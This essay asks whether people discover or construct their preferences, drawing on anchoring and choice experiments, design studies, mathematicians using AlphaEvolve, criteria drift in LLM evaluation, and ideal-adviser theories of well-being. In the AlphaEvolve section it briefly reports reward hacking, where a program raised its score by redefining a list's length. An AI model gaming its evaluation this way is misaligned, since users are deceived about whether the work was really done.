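In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could influence what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number (the "anchor"), then named the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Although their prices depended on an arbitrary number, more than 95% of the students sensibly valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

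A student may not know what a keyboard costs and may take any number as a hint. So in their next experiments, Ariely and colleagues played people a high-pitched scream through headphones, then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People first asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents later wanted about 40 cents on average, while those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

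The order of the noises also affected the prices. In an experiment with 90 students and longer noises, some students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and others priced them in reverse. Students who started with the shortest noise wanted $5.56 for the 300-second noise, while those who started with the longest wanted $3.65. They all seem to have begun with a rough figure and then adjusted it up or down. By the convergence test, these students partly made their prices.

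The participants also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and neither the anchor nor the order affected where they placed it. They may have already known quite well how much they disliked the noise compared with a missed bus, but had no idea how many dollars that was worth. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers go further and argue that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

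### What happened when others tried anchors

Later results were mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they failed to replicate one of the noise experiments, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

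In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it obvious to participants that the anchor was random. Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls wanted €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also compared earlier experiments that used real payments. Anchors affected prices where people could have taken them as information about the good, but not where people could see that they were random. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought their social security number was informative.

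The comparison includes only a few experiments with plainly random anchors, but much larger collections of evidence support the same conclusion. *50 Years of Anchoring* combines 2,603 results, many of them about factual guesses rather than preferences, and reports a large overall effect. Its published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports smaller effects or none when the anchors were random numbers or people had money at stake.

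This weakens the keyboard result considerably. A student who takes a number as a hint about a keyboard's price may be forming a belief about keyboards without changing her preference. The order effect is harder to explain this way, because the two groups differed only in which noise they priced first. But it comes from one experiment, in which 90 students put dollar amounts on a noise that nobody normally buys or sells.

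### The case for found preferences

Plott proposed his discovered preference hypothesis in 1996, after failing to get rid of preference reversals. He thinks people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to take care before their choices reflect them. This is more cautious than Stigler and Becker's assumption of stable tastes, since it allows people's first choices to be badly confused. It predicts that reversals become rarer with experience.

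Some evidence supports this. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) report that Grether and Cox made reversals less common.

But people can become consistent without converging on the same preferences. A man who chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher can become consistent by changing either his choice or his price. If people always adjusted their later answer to match their earlier one, they would all end up consistent, but which bet they preferred would depend on which question they had answered first. Something similar happened when Ariely and colleagues auctioned the noises. Bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, but the bids of groups that had started with an anchor of 10 cents did not move toward those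 of groups that had started with $1.

In the wine experiment, trading also moved people's prices closer to the initial average of their trading group, with the average distance falling from €2.06 to €1.64. Ioannidis and colleagues note that people may have been conforming, or using other people's bids to estimate the wine's shop price. Neither explanation would mean that they had found out how much they liked the wine.

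The economist John List collected better evidence for Plott at a sports memorabilia market, where he studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. He gave each person one of two souvenirs at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should accept, however popular each souvenir is. For example, if 70% of people prefer a ticket stub to a certificate, 30 of 100 people given the stub should exchange it, and 70 of 100 given the certificate should, for a total of 100 out of 200. In List's study (2003), fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors accepted, compared with nearly half of professional dealers.

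The souvenir a dealer received first hardly affected which one he ended up with, so the dealers pass the convergence test on this point. But they may have been thinking about resale, in which case they had a steady preference for money and perhaps none between the souvenirs. People who do not get attached to their possessions may also be more likely to become dealers. List also found a weaker effect among visitors who traded often, but some of them may have traded often because they were already willing to part with things.

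Experience could also make preferences stable without revealing any that already existed. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product. A wine drinker may choose almost at random in her first year, get used to what she bought, and choose completely consistently ten years later. To show that she had found her preference, we would need to know that she would have come to prefer the same wine even if she had started with different ones.

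The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that people have what he calls inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like things they may never have encountered. Someone may be disposed to love a device that nobody has invented yet, and she will discover this once she uses it. He argues that researchers have concentrated on situations that make preferences look constructed, such as asking people to weigh unfamiliar features on a page. A buyer who can't say whether she wants a "medium" pillow may know as soon as she lies on one.

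This is a fair complaint about many of the experiments, and it suggests that people should converge more once they have used the thing itself. However, it also points to a limit of the convergence test. Suppose the potter would have come to love throwing bowls on any wheel, with any teacher. She would pass the test even though she had no desire to throw bowls before she tried it. Convergence shows that her route made little difference, but no experiment on routes can show whether her earlier disposition already counted as a preference. The same question arose about the boy's palate in Lamb's story.

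### Liking something more after choosing it

In an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1950s, people rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate the objects again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when preferences do not change. Suppose a woman would rate a toaster 7 and a coffee maker 5 on most days, but today she gives both a 6. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more, which reveals a preference that her first ratings did not show. Next week she rates them 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, although she likes each one as much as she did before.

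One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. If the gap grows by 0.5 among people who choose between the two ratings, and by 0.3 among people who choose afterwards, only the remaining 0.2 can be an effect of choosing. Another is to make the choice meaningless. Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to pick between two holiday destinations, telling them the names would flash too briefly to read. The researchers flashed nonsense instead, then told people which destination they had "chosen". People rated that destination higher afterwards, but not if a computer had made the choice.

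A meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues (2021) found that choosing had a moderate effect on preferences across studies that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the older studies suggested. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the research as showing that this happens most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. These people already have a preference that a choice can make more definite, so the change looks more like refinement than replacement.

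Sharot's blind choices are probably the clearest failure of the convergence test, since what people picked could not reflect what they already liked. Someone who believes she chose Greece may well come to like it more because she infers that she must have liked it all along, as a defender of fixed goals might say. But her inference is mistaken, and if she now looks forward more to a trip to Greece, the mistake has changed what she wants.

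### Small choices and final ends

A bet is a means to money. The men who reversed their preferences presumably all wanted more money throughout, and were confused about which bet would serve them better. Likewise, the students who put different prices on the noise all wanted to be paid and to avoid the noise. Someone who thinks that final ends are fixed can therefore accept nearly all of these results, hardly any of which would have surprised Hume. The choices between holidays come closer to final ends, since people usually want a holiday for its own sake, but a slightly higher rating for Greece is a much smaller change than the student's love of music or Flint's loss of interest in running a company.

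The experiments are also short, and they vary the question far more than the tool. The sessions with noises lasted about 25 minutes. Sharot and her colleagues later found that the effect of choosing a holiday destination lasted two and a half to three years, so a brief event can have a lasting influence. By contrast, John and Shelley wore their Fitbits every day, and the potter spent a year at her wheel. Studies of designers and of people who write with AI involve real tools but seldom follow anyone for that long.

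Lending camera buyers different lenses would come closer to the potter's case if everyone then had both for six months. If those who began with landscapes still preferred them, it would be hard to say that they had only discovered that preference, because everyone would have had the chance to learn what both lenses could do.

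## What studies of people at work with tools show

People in a choice experiment usually spend about an hour choosing among bets or noises that someone else has picked. Researchers who study design and computing have instead watched people do their own kind of work with sketches, briefs and software, and often report that the goal changed along the way. In many of these cases, the change was to a plan, a brief or the instructions for a machine, which can change while the person still wants the same thing.

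### A school, a photocopier and a litter bin

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, describes designing as a conversation with the materials of a situation in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). In his account, a designer draws something, notices that the drawing has consequences she did not intend, sees the problem differently and draws something else. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview with Bennett (1996), Schön says that designers keep forming "new appreciations" as they make new moves, which suggests that what they value can change as well as what they know.

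His main example is a twenty-minute review in which an architecture teacher, Quist, helps a student, Petra, who is stuck on a design for an elementary school because she can't fit the building to the contours of a sloping site. Quist lays tracing paper over her sketches and tells her to start from a regular geometry, even an arbitrary one. He sets three L-shaped classroom blocks into the slope, which drops about 15 feet, so that each block stands about 5 feet below the next. The children are at most that tall, and he sees that the spaces between levels could become nooks for them. Petra had treated the gallery as a passageway, but by the end it has become, in Quist's words, "the major thing".

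The new geometry and the three levels are better ways to get a school that works on this site. The gallery could be a refinement of that goal, because wanting a good school doesn't determine whether a gallery should be central to it. But Quist is the one who treats the gallery as central. He compares it to something the architect Alvar Aalto would invent to give a building order, so he may have liked that kind of order long before he saw Petra's drawings. Petra says the new layout makes more sense, but she worries about how people will get through the library.

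Her six classrooms were too small to do much with, so she had already combined them into the three L shapes herself. She found that this put neighbouring grades together, which was "more what I wanted to do educationally anyway". If we take her at her word, she had the educational goal before she drew the layout that served it.

Schon and Wiggins explain in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* that Roger Simmonds observed the studio for a mid-1970s study of architectural education and invented the two names. The example is therefore a single real lesson. Teachers are supposed to change what their students aim at, so Quist might have changed his student's goals even without the tracing paper.

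The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, known for her research on people using a photocopier, argues that people use a plan as a resource and depart from it as circumstances change, and that the plan does not by itself determine what they do (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, *How Systems Treat Intent*, 2026). For example, an office worker who plans to make double-sided copies might settle for single-sided ones when the machine jams. She has given up her plan, but she still wants copies in time for her meeting. Suchman's claim is about means, so someone who thinks goals are fixed can accept it.

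In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud as they worked. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. When a designer wanted to know something, such as what passengers thought, an experimenter handed over a sheet of information.

One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then realised that the train's toilets were already a disposal system, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. Dorst and Cross write that he "adopts a new goal, namely to change this also". He began designing a container that would suck in and compress litter.

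If the designer would have objected the day before to toilets that empty onto the track, he only learned that something he disliked was happening. But he had just thought of dropping litter through the floor himself, so he can't have objected very firmly to leaving things on the track. Perhaps he had never decided how much it mattered, and hearing about the toilets made him decide, in which case he refined his goal. Information changed his mind, rather than a sketch, though he asked for that information only because of an idea he had while designing.

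The designers all interpreted the brief differently. Some began by deciding whether to put the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners first. Another widened his task from a bin to a whole system, then narrowed it again, and dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat because he was short of time. Kruger and Cross analysed protocols of nine experienced industrial designers doing the same task. They found that some worked mainly from the problem and others from a solution, from new information or from what they already knew. Such habits could lead designers to read a brief differently before they have drawn anything.

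All nine designers in Dorst and Cross's study had the idea of collecting newspapers separately, and all of them thought it was original. All 21 students in an earlier study with the same brief had the idea too. But they had all read the same information, which mentioned newspapers in several places and said that they made up 40% of the contents of the bins, so their agreement may not show that they had found something already there, as the convergence test might suggest. They also agreed about a product, not necessarily about what they wanted.

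Dorst and Cross describe this as the "co-evolution" of problem and solution. A designer notices that newspapers cause several kinds of trouble and thinks of keeping them out of the bin. He then sees the task as partly about newspapers and adapts his product accordingly. This refines the brief if the brief left open how to treat newspapers. But the client wrote the brief, and a designer can reinterpret it while keeping the goals he started with, such as producing a better design than his competitors.

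*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that such episodes also occurred regularly when designers worked in a team, and that they were associated with expressions of uncertainty. This association fits both refinement and discovery equally well. People who have not settled what they want are likely to sound unsure, but people can also be unsure about a preference they already have, as the camera buyer was.

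### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a system made by the researchers' employer, the AI company Google DeepMind. They define "intentmaking" as discovering, defining and refining the goals of an experiment by interacting with an AI system. This covers both discovering a goal and refining one a person already has, so we have to look at the cases to see which took place.

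AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and selection. It uses large language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text and code, to propose changes to a program. It then scores the new versions and uses the results to guide further changes. A user has to supply three artefacts:

1. A problem statement in ordinary language.
2. An initial program, typically a naive solution for the system to improve.
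3. An evaluation function, which scores every candidate and which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

An AI assistant drafts all three from a short description. The user can edit and quickly test the drafts before starting a run that may last for days.

Over three months, 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used the system on problems they chose. They created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and their work led to several published papers. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed participants after three or four weeks, and analysed experiment logs and messages from a shared discussion channel.

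The kissing-number example comes from an earlier nine-month phase with the company's own experts. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, exactly six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. The experts typically began with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting in as many spheres as possible. They found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a time-limited search that improved the starting points and the search method together, rather than asking directly for the best arrangement. They refined their problem statement to get the system to look for what they already wanted.

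The 11 mathematicians seem to have been in a similar position, since Bäuerle and colleagues report that they often knew what answer they were looking for. One knew that scores around −0.5 would be interesting and could see that an experiment was unlikely to reach them. Another, who worked on the same problem about matrices throughout, started with short experiments and gradually adjusted the set-up before running it for several days.

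In one exchange, a participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts, or hyperplanes, as possible. AlphaEvolve was making little progress because counting the cuts didn't show when it was getting close. The participant asked whether near misses could receive partial scores, and a member of the development team suggested rewarding five cuts that cover almost everything. The participant thought slicing most of the edges would be a natural measure but warned that cutting 99% of them is very different from cutting them all. The team member then proposed a high penalty for missed edges.

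Some invented numbers show why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a candidate's score is the number of cuts plus a penalty multiplied by the fraction of edges missed, and lower scores are better. With a penalty of 50, five cuts that miss 1% of the edges score 5 + 50 × 0.01 = 5.5, which beats the score of 6 for six cuts that miss none. With a penalty of 200, the five cuts score 7 and lose. The participant already wanted every edge cut, so in working out how to make the score reflect that, the two of them were learning about means.

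The same is true of most reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the user wants. One program, for example, redefined what the length of a list meant. The mathematician who had to close that loophole had probably never thought about such a trick, but would have rejected it at any time.

Refinement is more likely where participants began with a less definite idea of what they wanted. One deliberately did not think for long about what they wanted the system to do, because it would be easier to see its guess and correct it. The participant needed some standard to correct the guess, but may not have had one on every point before seeing it. Others tried ideas they would not otherwise have had the time or confidence to pursue. These were new ends-in-view, though they may all have served an old wish to solve problems in their field. One participant compared using AlphaEvolve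 to playing a computer game and could imagine doing it all day. This enjoyment could be the start of a new final end, like the potter's love of throwing bowls, but many mathematicians already enjoy exploring.

Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one system and one subject, and that participants had no strict limits on computing costs. Someone paying for each run might think harder about what they wanted before starting. The developers also gave advice during the study, so some of the changes came from talking to a person who knew the system well.

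In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) later used the idea of intentmaking as background for their own chat program. They first consulted eight experienced users of language models and found that many could not put what they wanted into words until the session prompted them to reflect. People can want something without being able to describe it, so the finding fits discovery of a goal at least as well as refinement of one.

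### Criteria that change during grading

People who build products with language models often judge the outputs against written criteria. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that developers revised these criteria as they graded. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and compare it to teachers changing a marking scheme after seeing their students' mistakes. The criteria also came to depend on the particular outputs, so a developer who switches to another model may have to rethink them.

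Suppose a developer wants a model to write clear, short summaries of customer complaints. She reads one that includes a customer's home address and adds a rule against including home addresses. She would always have objected to that, so she has only spelled out something she already wanted. After reading some summaries in bullet points and others in prose, she decides that only prose is clear enough. If none of her earlier concerns favoured prose, she has refined her goal. She then finds that the model cannot keep to her 50-word limit and raises it to 80. This is a concession to the tool, and she would probably go back to 50 with a better model.

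Later research supports the basic finding. Participants in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) often made their criteria more specific, which could mean that they were refining their goals or that they were stating more fully what they had meant all along. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both experts and lay people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to those particular outputs, and asks the same about criteria written by a language model, which also changed. A model's criteria can presumably change without the model caring about anything, so changed criteria are weak evidence that a person's goals have changed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats criteria drift as established and presents a scoring tool designed around it.

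A grader who sees only polite replies has no reason to write a rule against rudeness, even if she hates it, so the dependence on particular outputs isn't necessarily a failure of the convergence test. It would be more informative to have two people grade outputs from different models and then swap. If they had agreed about similar outputs beforehand but disagreed about the same ones after both had seen everything, the order in which they saw the outputs would probably have affected what they wanted.

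In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave ten people a chat program that marks whether each reply meets the user's goals and explains why, and gave another ten a version without these features. Participants had 15 minutes to produce an article for two imaginary bosses, one who wanted informal language and rich imagery and another who wanted formal language and facts.

Coscia and colleagues report that the explanations often encouraged users to reconsider or revise their goals. However, they had assigned the six main goals themselves and locked them in the program. In one example, a participant first thought that a reply did not meet a goal, then changed their mind when the program pointed to passages they had missed. The participant had learned something about the article, but their goal had not changed. Another participant read a reply and wanted to turn different goals "up and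 down". The bosses' instructions did not say how to balance formality against imagery, so this may have been refinement, as it was for the man buying a suit. The explanations did not always persuade people. One participant complained of "fighting the LLM for what I wanted", and users rated the accuracy of the program's verdicts at an average of only 2.9 out of 5.

### What users have already settled

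Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design. They distinguish users by how far they have decided what they want. Users with no settled goal benefit from seeing possible results, and those with a broad goal benefit from having it broken into parts they can specify. Users with a settled goal mainly need to confirm or correct the system's interpretation of it.

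One person can be in all these positions at once. Suppose a woman asks an AI system for a birthday invitation. She has a particular photograph in mind but forgets to mention it. She doesn't care which typeface the system uses. She doesn't know whether she wants the invitation to be funny, but she will reject some versions when she sees them. Asking about the photograph reveals what she wants without changing her goal. Choosing a typeface settles a detail of the plan. Only her goal for the tone could be refined, and even there the versions may help her discover a taste she already has.

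A large share of the papers that Ram and colleagues reviewed concerned requests that were not yet specific enough to act on. This shows that designers often build systems for people with unfinished goals, but not how many users have them. Ram and colleagues classified what each system assumed about its users, and they point out that one cannot infer a user's state of mind from a description of a system. They also claim that users offered a different set of options would have wanted something different. Their review does not test this claim, which is plausible for the tone of the invitation but much less so for the photograph.

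### The missing comparison

The main weakness of these studies is that few of their cases clearly show a new or refined goal. Most of the studies are also small, but that matters less, since even one clear case would count against the view that all goals are fixed. Interviews and thinking aloud record how people describe a change, and people say "discover" about nearly everything, as Flint did. Someone who is pleased with a result may also come to believe that she always wanted it. A record of what people wanted before they started would help.

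None of the studies shows what goals the same person would have formed with a different tool. Coscia and colleagues gave two groups different versions of their program and could have compared the goals each group formed, but they had fixed the main goals in advance. Dorst and Cross gave every designer the same brief and the same information, so they could see how the designers differed but not what sketching contributed.

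A better study could give 40 designers the litter brief and ask them at the start and end to rank cost, appearance, comfort for passengers and convenience for cleaners. Half would sketch on paper for a week while the other half used an AI image generator, and then they would swap for a second week. Suppose about 5 in each group ranked appearance first at the start, and at the end 12 of those who began with the image generator did, compared with 6 of those who began on paper. As with the two camera lenses, everyone would have used both tools by then, so the starting tool would probably have affected what they wanted. But the first ranking could also affect the result, because a designer with no view about cleaners might form one to answer. To check this, the researchers could skip the first ranking for half of each group and see whether their final rankings differed.

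## What follows for theories that base value on deliberation

Suppose the designers who began on paper and those who began with an image generator still ranked appearance differently after using both tools. The question of what designers would want with full experience would then have two answers. That is a problem for philosophers who explain what is good for a person by what she would want after informed and careful thought. They can accept that people's present goals are often mistaken, but they need careful thought to produce a definite set of goals. If people form goals while using tools, the goals they reach after careful thought may depend on which tools they happened to start with.

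### Advisers, equilibrium and standpoints

On an ideal-adviser theory, something is good for a person if a better-informed version of her would want it for her. Loeb (1995) cites two influential versions. Peter Railton holds that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his situation with full and vivid knowledge and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means. Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, whereas Railton requires full information. Railton is also unusual in asking what the informed person would want his actual self to want.

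Suppose Joan, a beginner, wonders whether to hire a violin teacher. A version of Joan who knew everything about the violin would not want a teacher for herself, but Joan needs one. In a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton therefore asks what a fully informed version of a person (A+) would want the actual person (A) to seek in A's own circumstances. Joan's A+ would want her to hire the teacher.

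Michael Smith uses a similar adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to explain what people have reason to do. He adds that all fully rational people would give the same advice about the same circumstances.

On these theories, an ideal adviser's wishes make something good for the person and are not merely evidence that it is. If two ideal advisers disagree about what is good for Joan, no further fact can show which of them is right, whereas two doctors who disagree about a drug can test it on patients, and one of them may turn out to be wrong.

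Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for the state a person reaches when her general principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together, after she has revised each to suit the other. Someone who thinks promises always bind, but would break a lunch date to take an injured child to hospital, has to give up the principle or change her mind about the lunch date. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks how much weight such a person should give to a simple principle and how much to her intuitions. In physics, people can find out which weighting tends to lead to the truth, but they cannot do that for values if reaching the equilibrium is what makes a value correct.

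Constructivists such as Sharon Street base a person's reasons on her own judgements, without an adviser. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's 2008 definition, on which something is a reason for a person to act if her judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from a later version, on which a claim about what someone should do is true if it follows from her practical point of view. For example, Joan may think that wanting to play well gives her a reason to practise at five in the morning, but that judgement fails if she also thinks she owes her neighbours a quiet night.

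Walden contrasts Street with Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard, who think that reasoning about what to do commits a person to certain duties. Street thinks the content of a person's reasons depends on the values that person happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* also describes a narrower constructivism about morality, on which people ought to accept the principles they would agree to in idealised deliberation.

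### One musician and two instruments

Suppose that at 20 Joan wants "to make music" but has no more specific aim. She will spend five years learning the violin and five learning the piano, with equally good teachers. Whichever she learns first, by 30 she will play both equally well, have heard the same pieces, and know the same facts about musicians' lives.

If she starts with the violin, she plays in groups from her first year, because so much violin music needs other players. She comes to love fitting her part to theirs. When she turns to the piano, she finds it lonely and uses it mainly to study scores. At 30, her settled aim is to play in a string quartet.

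If she starts with the piano, she plays the melody, bass and harmony herself, and she comes to love shaping a whole piece. When she later joins a quartet, she is frustrated to have only one of the four parts. At 30, her settled aim is to play alone and write for the piano. In both cases, she can describe the other aim fairly, thinks about it for a month, and keeps her own.

Suppose she would rate four possible lives out of 10 as follows:

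| Life | Violin first | Piano first |
|---|---|---|
| String quartet | 9 | 5 |
| Solo piano | 5 | 9 |
| Pianist in a chamber group | 8 | 8 |
| No music | 2 | 2 |

The case is invented, and there is little experimental evidence for anything like it. Ariely and colleagues found that order affected the prices people put on noises, but they did not show that it affected people's final ends. Anyone who thinks Joan's goals were fixed will say that one order kept her from discovering what she would always have loved more. By the convergence test, that is plausible only if she would come to the same preference in either order after more years at both instruments.

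Familiar attachments suggest that order can matter in this way. Carlsmith notes that people who grow up attached to one town or family would have become attached to others had they grown up elsewhere. A woman who loves Leeds can spend ten years in Bristol, learn everything there is to like about it, and still want to go home.

### What the adviser has to live through

Some knowledge comes only with experience, which is a problem for the reply that an adviser who knew everything about both instruments could tell Joan at 20 which aim would be better for her. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot fully imagine what it will be like for her, and she can't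 assume that she will judge it by her present preferences.

The adviser needs such experiences too. As Rosati (1995) describes these theories, full information includes what it would be like to live each of our possible lives. David Sobel argues in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that no one could take in all these lives and still be able to compare them. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Joan's adviser must take up either the violin or the piano first, so she will end up with one of Joan's two aims. If she only reads reports, she will know what quartet players say about their lives, but not what it is like to love playing in a quartet.

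Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. Joan's adviser would then take up each instrument with no memory of the others. But at the end she would remember loving the quartet above everything and loving solo playing above everything, and she would need a standard for choosing between them. Joan's standard at 20 was only "to make music". The adviser could prefer the more intense memory, but Joan never asked her to judge by intensity.

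Railton's A+ does not avoid this difficulty. Although he is thinking about Joan's life rather than his own, what he wants for her still depends on what he has come to care about. He may also be too unlike her to be much use. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he cannot explain to the original Carlsmith. Joan might happily spend a winter working out how a fugue fits together, but an adviser who understood it at a glance could hardly remember why anyone would enjoy that.

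Smith has a better reply, because he allows that a person's preferences can be part of her circumstances. Every rational adviser could then agree that Joan should join a quartet if she has come to love quartets, and play alone if she has come to love playing alone. But this agreement does not help Joan at 20, who has to decide which kind of musician to become.

### When a tool produces the approval

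In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they cannot have without realizing why. The fox changes his belief about the grapes' taste, which Hume would call a mistake of fact. Elster is more concerned with cases in which the desire itself changes. He distinguishes these from cases in which a person deliberately trains herself to be content with what she can get.

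Suppose Joan's flat has no room for a piano. After a few years with the violin, she says that playing the piano is no better than typing. She has thought about it carefully and approves of her own taste. If a friend then lends her a room with a piano and her contempt disappears within a week, she was probably like the fox, disdaining the piano because she couldn't have one. If her contempt lasts, this tells us less, because a preference that began for that reason may have become a settled taste. The comparison with the fox doesn't fit the case where Joan learned the violin first and then spent five years at a piano she could use whenever she liked.

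A tool can also lead its user to approve of it through what it makes easy. Suppose Joan practises with an app that scores her accuracy, and comes to care about the score more than the music. This is value capture. If asked whether the app has been good for her, she may say yes because her score has gone up.

Carlsmith gives the similar example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows he would be converted may see the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", since many ways of changing a person would also lead them to approve of the change.

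Joan may have the same problem even without an app or a persuasive book. If she learned the violin first, she recommends it to beginners because it teaches them to listen to other players. If she learned the piano first, she recommends that because it lets them hear the whole piece. Either way, she approves of her training by a standard she learned from it.

Her approval at 20 would be free of this influence, but it is not a good test either. String quartets might have bored her at that age, so she could have objected to the lessons that taught her to enjoy them.

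### Looking for common ground

A defender of ideal advisers could count only the advice that Joan would get on every acceptable route her adviser might have taken. Both columns of the table rank every life with music above the life without it, so on this view music is good for Joan. But the columns rank the three musical lives differently. Even the chamber group does not beat the quartet on both routes, since it scores 8 to the quartet's 9 on the violin-first route.

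The defender might average the scores, which gives the chamber group 8 and the other two musical lives 7 each. But Joan would not choose the chamber group at 30 on either route. Averaging also assumes that a 9 means the same thing on both routes. Carlsmith warns that averaging, voting or bargaining between idealised selves again raises the question of which procedure to use.

Partial agreement can still be useful. Carlsmith says that none of the people he might plausibly become through reflection would devote his life to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him. But how much agreement there is depends on which routes through reflection count. If a third teacher humiliated Joan until she hated all music, and that route counted too, there would no longer be agreement that music was good for her.

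### Judging how she got there

One way to exclude the humiliating teacher is to judge how Joan formed her aim rather than the aim itself. Reasonable rules might be that nobody deceives or threatens her, she can stop when she likes, and she has a real chance to try the alternatives. These rules exclude the third teacher, the flat with no room for a piano, and an app whose makers hide how they want it to affect her. But learning the violin first and learning the piano first both satisfy the rules, so they explain why neither of Joan's aims is defective but give no reason to prefer one.

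The rules for reflection need some authority, and Carlsmith considers three possible sources. If the authority doesn't depend on the person's attitudes at all, there must be some other reason why she should, for example, decide when calm rather than when emotional. If it comes from her actual attitudes, she may be torn about how to reflect, or she may favour a bad way of doing it. If it comes from the attitudes she would have after ideal reflection, the account is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system.

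These objections are strong against detailed rules but weaker against modest ones. Joan would probably reject deception at 20 and, whichever route she took, at 30. This gives the rule against deception some authority without appealing to an ideal self. But in at least one of these cases, she would not accept a rule that beginners must start with the piano.

### Accepting more than one answer

Rosati notes that ideal-adviser theories already allow several lives to tie for best. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a reason to think Joan's two lives might tie. It argues that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it. The Joan who learned the violin first rates the solo life only 5, but she would not be leading it. The Joan who would lead it rates it 9, the same rating the quartet player gives her own life.

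This standard is too easy to meet on its own. A woman who has come to live for her accuracy score might also give her life a 9. We still need the rules about deception and access to alternatives to question how she came to feel that way.

"Equally good" may also be too precise for this case. If the two lives were worth exactly 9 each, adding one free concert ticket to the quartet life would make it better, and Joan at 20 should choose it for the ticket. That is hard to believe. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options like these "on a par", meaning neither is better and they are not exactly equal, but people can still compare them.

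Carlsmith thinks people can tolerate a good deal of this. He suggests that Joan could treat her possible future selves as candidate advisers and listen to them as much or as little as she likes. When they disagree, she has to choose rather than work out which of them is right. He says she could reject their advice even if they all agreed, because what she would want under certain conditions is only one more fact for her to respond to.

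This fits Joan's choice of instrument well but is harder to accept when all her advisers agree. If on every acceptable route she would regret giving up music, that is a strong reason to think giving it up would be a mistake. Carlsmith also admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice can be more than arbitrary. Callard's suggestion that an aspirant's later self sets the standard does not help Joan choose, because she has two possible later selves.

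### Divers and anglers put a price on the sea bed

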